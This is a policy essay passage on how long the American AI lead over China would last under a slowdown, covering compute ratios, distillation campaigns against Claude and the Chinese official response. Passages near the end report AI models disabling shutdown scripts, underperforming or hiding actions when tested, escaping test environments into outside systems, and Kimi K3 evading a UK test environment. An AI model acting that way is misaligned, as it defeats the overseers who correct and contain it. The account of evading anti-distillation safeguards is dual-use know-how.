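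Public tests also make Chinese models look better than they are. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on benchmarks with public questions and benchmarks with secret ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Chinese models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. An American government study in May found a similar gap. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. His work predates GLM-5.2, so it doesn't show whether the newest models have the same weakness.

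Benchmarks also stop measuring the lead well once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, because a better model can barely score higher. New, harder questions separate the scores again. In Mozilla's data, which stopped at 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its set of tests in between and American companies had released stronger models, so some of the apparent widening is real and some comes from the new tests, but it is hard to say how much of each.

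All these comparisons date a model from its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out, so the American lead is probably longer than the gap between release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which would raise Epoch's estimate from seven months to nine. The size of the adjustment is one analyst's judgement, but it is hard to dispute that any adjustment should lengthen the lead.

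Seven months is therefore a fair figure to calculate with, and if anything a low one.

### The cost if China keeps its pace

Suppose Chinese developers keep their present speed whatever American developers do. If American developers slow to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. If they slow to 80% of full speed, it lasts 35 months. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months, where s is the leader's new speed as a share of the old one.

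A seven-month lead allows the same total delay whether the slowdown is sharp or mild. At half speed, the Americans take 14 months over work that would have taken seven. At 80% speed, they take 35 months over work that would have taken 28. Either way, they gain seven months for safety research before China draws level. Amodei treats the lead as a budget in this sense, but on these numbers it is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. A government that insisted on staying three months ahead could delay by only four months.

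Halving compute is different from halving the speed of development, though people often conflate them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP thinks this advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months. The same conversion can be used for smaller and larger changes.

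| Change | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| Training costs rise by 1% | 1.4 days |
| Training costs rise by 2% | 2.8 days |
| Training costs rise by 10% | 2 weeks |
| American compute falls by a quarter | 1.3 months |
| American compute falls by half | 3.25 months |
| American compute falls by three-quarters | 6.5 months |
| Chip sales to China cut the American advantage from tenfold to twofold | 7.5 months |

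The table assumes that every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, which has been roughly true but may not stay true. It also assumes that a company whose costs rise by 2% will use 2% less compute, though the company might spend more money instead. Finally, it assumes that each loss happens only once. A company that gives up half its chips and then grows as fast as before falls back 3.25 months and stays there, whereas one that works at half speed loses another six months every year. A cap that held American compute flat would be more like the second case, because the lead would shrink by another 3.25 months each time Chinese compute doubled.

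The 16-fold figure is uncertain too. Parrack's estimate of about nine-fold would give a lead of a little over ten months by the same conversion. Comparing individual sites gives a ratio nearer to IFP's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. National totals could also overstate the American lead, because American chips are divided among several competing companies. If Beijing gathered most of China's chips into a single project, that project would be less far behind any one American company.

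### Safety rules and chip sales

The safety rules that legislators have discussed would cost very little on this scale. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost, using as examples bills that require large developers to publish safety policies and test for dangerous capabilities. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same. He thought training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People who work at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

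A 2% rise in costs reduces a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold, which shortens the lead by three days under IFP's conversion. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, so the loss would be three to six days.

He concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there could be ten such burdens. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would together multiply costs by 2.6 and use up about four and a half months of the lead. That would be a serious loss, but it would require both a tenfold error and ten sets of rules. His estimate is more likely to be wrong about delay. A rule that kept a company from starting its next training run for a month would use up a month of the lead, however little the testing cost. His 1% includes some allowance for delay, so it holds for rules about as light as the ones he describes, but not for a licensing system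 with a long queue.

Chip exports affect the American lead far more than the 2% rise in training costs does. The projections Alexander uses for the compute each country would add in 2026 also come from IFP. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington allowed the sale of the advanced chips then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about two. That drop from ten to two would shorten the lead by 7.5 months, about eighty times as much as the rise in training costs would. These ratios compare new chips, not all the chips each country owns, so the loss would build up over a few years, but it would eliminate the entire present lead.

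Some of those who most oppose slowing down have supported such sales. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", and notes that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. One argument for doing both is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips may stay dependent on American technology, and China may put less effort into making its own. Alexander thinks this is naive, since the Chinese government wants self-sufficiency in any case and can buy foreign chips while it builds a domestic industry. Even if he is wrong, someone who believes that every month counts needs to explain why losing several months to chip sales is acceptable when losing days to safety testing is not.

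### How fast following works

All of this assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. They may not be able to, because part of their speed comes from following the Americans.

American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. They give a model a problem, let it try many approaches, and reward the ones that succeed. This is expensive because most attempts fail. Once a company has released the resulting model, a follower can skip much of the search by sending it many questions in the areas it cares about, recording the answers and whatever reasoning is visible, and training its own model to produce similar answers. The follower still has to build the underlying model with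 its own chips, but it can start its own reinforcement learning from a much better position. By the time it has finished, the leader has usually released a stronger model, and the follower repeats the process.

In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

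Copying answers is one form of what ChinaTalk calls drafting, after the cyclist who rides behind another to save effort. New training datasets and practice environments are expensive when frontier companies first buy them, but often go on wider sale months later for much less. Research ideas spread through blog posts and parties in San Francisco, and spies can steal secrets or whole models. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other companies had their own within months, sometimes using several times less compute. Epoch nevertheless doubts that such effects are big enough to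 make up for a large shortage of chips.

IFP estimates that distillation alone recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that the American compute advantage should produce, which is equivalent to about a fourfold increase in chips. The result matches the observed gap of six to seven months, but there isn't much evidence behind it. IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's experiments, in which the same company owned the teacher and student models and nothing about the teacher was hidden. The match doesn't prove much either, because the observed gap would look the same if Chinese engineers were making up part of the difference by using their chips better. ChinaTalk thinks they are not, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and so should find efficient methods sooner. It suspects that fast following as a whole is worth rather more than 6.5 months.

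### The campaigns and the countermeasures

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software on its own. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all regard this as a breach of their terms of service, and therefore of contract.

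Anthropic's figures then grew quickly. In June it told senators that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. In September it counted nearly 200 million exchanges by several Chinese developers. Alibaba held 151 million of these in about three months, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

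The number of exchanges doesn't show how much anyone learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three companies in the February disclosure had used Claude for and judged the effect very mixed. Much distillation is routine work, such as using one model to clean up data for another, and models from several companies could do it. But nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much use Anthropic failed to detect.

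American companies have since made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and run programs that flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. It also says they may reduce its revenue by 5 to 7%. At OpenAI, testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now recover it in less than 1%.

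Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Resellers in a Chinese grey market pass requests to Claude through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully protect it either. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct a plausible line of reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

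Coding is the hardest ability to protect from copying. When a software developer uses Claude to write a program, much of the work happens on the developer's own machine, so each action, such as editing a file or running a test, is visible there. A Chinese company can record these actions, run the finished code to check it, and train on whatever works without ever seeing Claude's reasoning. ChinaTalk believes coding is where Chinese developers have copied most and are closest to the Americans. Copying may also matter most for safety in coding, because a model that codes well can help build its successor or break into other people's systems.

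### How much Chinese progress depends on following

Several people who know Chinese AI well think Washington exaggerates the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that outputs from frontier models are a very efficient way to teach a new model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress or that losing them would stop it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. Another article in War on the Rocks (2026) notes that DeepSeek's efficient R1 model of January 2025 owed its breakthrough mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its methods for coordinating swarms of agents itself. It concludes that ending distillation would slow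 Chinese progress but not stop it.

This is a good argument against the view that China would stop making progress, but it does little to counter IFP, whose estimate already implies that Chinese developers would continue without distillation, but about 13 months behind instead of six or seven.

In July, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese parent company ByteDance, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology site LatePost, he said that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard ever to take the lead. Zhang acknowledged that the decision was causing the company to fall behind. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* argues that Chinese AI developers more generally tend to follow American ones, with Chinese equivalents of new American models arriving four to six months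 later. One person told its author that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

In November, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters. One person with knowledge of the project said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. That account rests on anonymous sources, and companies that miss deadlines have an incentive to blame outside causes. In the same month, though, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times its size. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Chinese developers can evidently respond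 to a shortage with better engineering at least some of the time.

Chinese AI companies also depend on American chips, which will make up about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Companies buy some of these chips legally, and smugglers bring in others. The legal purchases this year include more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. Renting is the largest channel. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to get training data to their rented servers, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

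On 19 November a new American rule began to restrict such rentals. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and a person familiar with its operations thought its next flagship might not appear until the middle of 2027. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin reports that Chan told Voice of America in writing that blocking distillation affects smaller updates soonest, while limits on rented compute will have a major effect on the large training runs behind new flagships. Operators already providing these services have until February 2027 to get permission to continue, and Huawei's chips may fill part of the gap during the year. The American advantage will grow beyond 16-fold if the rule works, but it may not if Chinese companies find other places to rent, as Moonshot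 is trying to do in Europe.

### Limits on inputs

ChinaTalk's December analysis distinguishes release delays from limits on what goes into AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research.

Limits on inputs would shorten the American lead, but by less than most people would guess, because each further step in capability needs several times more compute than the last. On IFP's figures, half the present American compute would still be eight times as much as China's, which would give a lead of 9.75 months before distillation. If distillation keeps recovering half of that, the observed lead would fall from 6.5 months to a little under five. With a quarter of the present compute, it would fall to just over three. If distillation instead recovers a fixed 6.5 months however short the lead is, half the compute would leave a lead of 3.25 months, and a quarter would leave none.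 A proportional loss seems more realistic when the gap is small, since a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

The same reasoning changes the estimate of how long a slowdown could last. In effect, IFP places the best Chinese model halfway between the American frontier and the level Chinese developers would reach with their own compute, which is 13 months behind. If American developers go at half speed while Chinese developers' own efforts continue at full speed, those efforts take 26 months to close the 13-month gap. Until then, the half of the American advantage that Chinese developers make up by copying keeps shrinking, because the models available to copy are improving more slowly. The lead therefore lasts 26 months at half speed instead of about 14, and 65 months at 80% speed. In either case, the slowdown delays American development by about 13 months in total.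 That is just within the range Amodei asked for, but it would leave the United States with no lead, and Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how much of a lead they would want.

Blocking distillation completely would not add to this. It would push Chinese models back to 13 months behind, after which their pace would no longer depend on American models, so the lead would also last 26 months at half speed. The lead would be more visible and easier to count on, which might matter politically. But Hindustan Times suggests that American companies could regret cutting their rivals off, because Chinese developers who have learned to advance without American models, as ByteDance is already trying to do, would be harder to keep behind.

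### Release delays

ChinaTalk expects a release delay to preserve the real gap between the United States and China, and perhaps widen it, because followers would have older models to copy.

If American companies delayed releases by another six months, the models they sell would be six months further behind their unreleased ones. If Chinese developers kept their pace, their public models would come within weeks of the American ones on sale, but the unreleased American models would be as far ahead as before. If having less to copy instead set Chinese developers back six months, they would fall to about a year behind the unreleased models, and the gap between public models would not change. *America First*, published on the website mtslive, calls it very plausible that pacing American AI would slow open models in other countries. The United States would keep the stronger models in both cases,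 but in the first, public benchmarks would seem to show that China had caught up, and politicians would probably find that hard to ignore.

A long delay would still eventually reduce the compute advantage, because companies buy chips with the money customers pay for new models. ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue American companies lost would go to Chinese ones. It also suggests that companies could combine release delays with limits on inputs, so that the delays would partly offset the lead lost to the limits.

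ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably keep its lead in both cases, and that this strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for an agreement with China. The conclusion seems sound for a slowdown of about a year, but it depends on the compute advantage staying near its present size and on Chinese developers relying on American models about as much as IFP believes. If Beren is right that distillation matters much less, delaying releases would do little to hold China back. A slowdown of several years would be longer than any of these estimates.

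### When AI speeds up its own development

A month of progress may matter more at some times than at others, and the arithmetic so far doesn't account for this. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the country that first reaches a certain level of capability will start to progress faster, and a short lead at that point could become a long one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, worries that Chinese developers are locking in what they learn from each generation of American models just as this threshold approaches. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped train itself.

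Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI triples the speed of research beyond the threshold. If the United States gets there seven months before China and uses the new speed, it will be ahead by 21 months of research at the old pace when China arrives. If American companies instead decline to automate their research and continue at the old pace, they will be only seven months ahead. If Chinese companies then automate theirs, they will gain two months every month and catch up in three and a half. The American lead would end 10.5 months after the United States reached the threshold, even though American companies never slowed below their old pace. It would have lasted 14 months if they had worked at half speed while Chinese companies stayed at the old pace.

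This is the best argument against assuming that a country with a lead can safely slow down at any time. It applies most strongly to limits on automated research, which people who fear a runaway process most want to slow. The argument is weaker if automated research needs a lot of compute, as it probably does. AI researchers and the experiments they design both run on chips, so a country with a sixteenth of the compute could run far fewer of both, and its research might not triple in speed. Researchers at Chinese companies have a related worry. They suspect that AI able to build its own successors will depend on sophisticated infrastructure that a company relying on distillation will not have built.

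## What China's government and developers say and do about slowing down

Statements by Chinese officials, newspapers and engineers in the autumn of 2026 were mostly hostile to Amodei's proposal, but few were about the pace of China's own development. People who say that Chinese developers would never slow down usually cite these statements.

### The replies of September

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about it. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance and serve nobody's interest, and that all parties should develop AI together for the good of humanity. He didn't say whether China would slow down or whether anyone should. According to The Korea Times' *China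 bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), the ministry was annoyed by Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, including by keeping its restrictions on chip sales.

The next day a reporter asked Guo more directly about the calls for a slowdown and how China assesses the risks of AI. His answer was milder, but again he neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "incredible speed" of AI made it more important to regulate well and to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

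Later accounts have made the ministry's first answer sound harsher. Faisal (2026) writes in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy. The claim about preserving American supremacy is closer to what state newspapers wrote than to Guo's words as Xinhua reported them.

The newspapers rejected the slowdown, mainly by questioning the motives behind it. *China Daily* called the executives' agreement a "coordinated play". Its editorial, quoted at length in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, accused them of wanting to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It also complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The *Global Times*,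 a more combative state newspaper, had called the essay a Cold War playbook the day before.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) sets out the fullest evidence for bad faith. Anthropic's plans for a record stock market listing were reported the day before Amodei's essay. The company had recently signed computing deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that testing and audit requirements would hold back smaller competitors more than the established companies that proposed them. The article also quotes David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, who had called the proposal regulatory capture, so he and the Chinese state press agreed on this point.

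These are fair reasons for Beijing to distrust those warning of the danger, but weak evidence about the danger itself. A company that sincerely wants a common slowdown may still buy chips while there isn't one. Chinese commentators made much the same prediction about American companies that Americans make about Chinese ones. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying, "No company will actually slow down". He thought each company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

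The same newspapers asked for talks. *China Daily* ended its editorial by saying the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. On 16 September the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, accused Washington of double standards over distillation but said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional" discussions, according to The Straits Times' *AI is not a ‘monopoly of great powers’, China’s top newspaper says* (2026).

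### An engineer's post and sixteen launches

Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, gave the reply that sounds most like the American race argument. He wrote that other companies' models would develop whether or not he slacked off. According to SBS's *'AI 속도조절론' 공개 반박한 중국*, a South Korean television report, he also wrote that those companies would then crush him without mercy, and that he had no choice but to join a cruel arms race because everyone else seemed bent on destroying themselves. The next day he said these were his personal views, not DeepSeek's position.

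Liu also had his own reason for not wanting the Americans to win. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) reports that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and that he feared a world in which a few companies controlled it and ordinary people could no longer improve their position. He compared Anthropic reaching general AI first to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though SBS reports that he admitted he was exaggerating a little. In terms of the earlier worked example, Liu sets v, the value of a rival's safe win, about as low as Anthropic does, and two governments that thought this way would be in a prisoner's dilemma. But Liu is one engineer, and he was writing more about companies than countries.

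People also cite the number of models Chinese companies release. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, citing the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia for the count of models, and treats this as a sign that Chinese companies have little appetite for pacing. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models that month. That is 1.6 launches per Chinese company and at least two launches or updates per American company, although the American count includes variants and the two counts may follow different rules.

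Neither number is strong evidence of willingness to slow down. Amodei published on 12 September, when more than a third of the month had passed, and companies normally work on a model for months before launching it. A launch count also gives a small update the same weight as a new flagship. Anyone who takes 16 launches as proof that Chinese developers refuse to slow down would have to conclude the same about the companies with 10 to 12 launches, whose leaders had just asked for a slowdown.

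### "Development is paramount"

The December statements are better evidence of refusal. On 2 December, at a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, several senior Chinese scientists and advisers responded to new essays in which Amodei and Altman said their companies had recently slowed some internal work. Amodei had also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. The *South China Morning Post* reported the discussion, and The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* summarises its report.

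Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Faisal quotes him opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". Gao wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also wanted rules requiring companies to report incidents.

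Both men thought slowing down in general was the wrong policy. Their objections didn't depend on chip controls or China's exclusion, so a fairer offer might not change their minds.

But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is quite close to what Amodei fears from self-improving AI, and the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, the restrictions Gao accepts would have to cover the process of building such systems as well as the finished ones, which would slow development somewhat.

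### What official texts say about losing control

Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since at least 2024, mainly in three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is guidance, not law, and comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

The first edition, published in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The second edition followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes its main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published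 by CNA, the new version also added the possibility that an AI's intelligence could leap suddenly and unexpectedly far before it started to gather resources and power. TC260 made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the aim was to guard against threats to human survival and development.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, the same day that Guo complained of fear-mongering. The preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch for the possibility that its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The framework also lists behaviour that companies and researchers have reported. Some models rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts after a user told them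 to stop. Others deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, when they noticed they were being tested. Others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, though the framework names no company. The document has about 130 pages in Chinese and English, so TC260 can hardly have written it in response to an essay published two days earlier.

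The document calls innovation and development the first priority and does not conclude that development should slow. It promises tolerance for new technology and prompt action against risks to human survival, and it calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. It also lists export controls by "certain countries" among the dangers to the supply chain, so it treats one of Amodei's main remedies as a risk even though it shares his worry about self-improvement.

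The same concern appears in leaders' speeches. In June Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should always remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and repeated the point at the White House in September. These statements commit nobody to much, but it would be hard to argue from them that Beijing regards loss of control as an idea invented abroad.

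In 2023, Chinese companies also held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules on generative AI, and released many of them after the rules took effect that August. The delay applied to releases rather than the pace of development, but it shows that Chinese developers will wait when their regulator wants them to.

More recently, on 3 December 2026, the day after the Hong Kong panel, DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold the weights (the trained parameters) of models it considers too dangerous. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that even the most powerful models would be open, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. The policy sorts models into three levels. The strictest applies to a model that matches or beats the leading closed models in at least one dangerous area, such as cyberattacks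 or loss of control. If DeepSeek cannot show a margin of safety for such a model, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some capabilities, according to the business site Inc. Russia. It will decide separately whether to offer the model through its own website.

DeepSeek defines the strictest level by comparison with its competitors, so the level will seldom apply while American models stay well ahead. If American companies slowed down and DeepSeek caught up, more of its models would fall under its toughest rules. This effect would be small, but it is the opposite of what the race argument predicts. However, the policy covers only the release of models, so DeepSeek is free to develop them as fast as it can.

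### Different parts of the Chinese system

"China" in the race argument covers people with different jobs and interests. The foreign ministry wants AI governance to go through the United Nations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) worries about models that get out of control. On 1 September, before Amodei's essay, one of its senior officials, Wang Lihong, singled out frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. In May, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry joined the CAC in issuing a policy on AI agents, while the government as a whole was pushing companies in every industry to adopt AI. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, sees the danger mainly in American models. He wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

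The exchange between Gao and Xue suggests that researchers are also divided. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. Chinese scientists and advisers helped steer *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

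Some of these experts have had their own institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing universities and research institutes that began in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It gave China a counterpart to the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected a new international body to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. It expected the CAC to keep running its own system at home and to maintain its influence by updating the framework every year.

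That body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, opened in Shanghai in July 2026. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that 29 countries have signed its founding agreement, none of them in the G7 or the European Union. It would be an awkward place to negotiate a slowdown with the United States, and American officials who wanted to discuss one might find it hard to tell which Chinese institution to approach.

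### What China is racing for

The race argument usually assumes that the United States and China both want to be first to build AI much more capable than people. Many observers think Beijing cares more about putting AI to work across the economy. The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* quotes Karson Elmgren of RAND as saying that the Chinese government concentrates on "concrete problems like economic growth and industrial upgrading". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly contrasts American companies chasing general AI with Chinese ones deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

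Official policy fits this account. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI throughout industry and services. Most of the figures in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) are about use. It reports that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers have adopted AI and that over 600 million people use generative AI. State media have an interest in reporting large numbers, but their choice of which numbers to promote is still informative.

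Several founders also want to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's destination was artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said general AI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Liu said he stayed at DeepSeek partly because of its work on "powerful, fast and universal" AI. Alibaba is thus pursuing both mass deployment and superintelligence, and a company can easily use revenue from the first to pay for the second.

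It is also unclear how far China's emphasis on "good enough" AI is a choice. Chinese companies have a fraction of the computing power of American ones, and a country without enough computing power to lead in the largest models has good reason to emphasise cheaper ones. China's priorities might change if it had more chips, or if its leaders decided after an American breakthrough that the frontier mattered more than they had thought.

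If China does put deployment first, limits on frontier development would harm China less than Washington tends to assume, since factories can keep adopting existing models. China would then have more reason to accept a mutual limit, and the United States would have less reason to fear that China was about to build superintelligence. Supporters of racing could rightly answer that it takes only one well-funded company with larger ambitions. But such a company would still need chips, and in 2023 the government showed that it could make companies wait.

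### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The Chinese and US governments have agreed to talk about AI, though not about slowing it down. During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the "next round" would take place in November, which implies that some contact had already occurred. *China Daily* had mentioned a planned AI-safety dialogue before the summit.

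Trump made clear that the dialogue would not cover slowing down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He believed the country was at least a year ahead and did not want to share its work, saying "I'm not looking to open it up." Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

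The agreement seems to have produced little by early December. Although Bessent described plans for the dialogue in November, the *South China Morning Post* found the status of both the talks and the incident channel unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong suggested that the two countries start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. They still need to do this, which suggests they are far from discussing limits on development.

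### Whether China would refuse a reciprocal offer

In September, Chinese officials and newspapers objected to Amodei's plan, which left China until last and came with chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. To Beijing, this could look like an invitation to stop catching up and then negotiate from further behind. A government could reject that package and still accept equal limits on both countries, perhaps in exchange for looser chip controls. The *Global Times* acknowledged that Amodei wanted to bring China under similar restrictions, but treated these as another attempt to lock in the American lead.

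Nobody knows how Beijing would answer a reciprocal offer, because no American government has made one. The September replies are therefore very little evidence of what China would accept in exchange for American restraint, though they show a good deal about how it regards American chip policy.

Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that if Chinese developers were as worried as official documents suggest, some of them might have slowed down on their own, but none has announced that it would. ByteDance accepted a slower pace when it gave up distillation, but it hoped to lead later. The advisers in Hong Kong heard that American companies had already slowed some of their work and still said that development came first. A Chinese company could argue that the leader should slow first because the most capable models are the most dangerous, but models slightly behind the frontier also carry risks.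 In August, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

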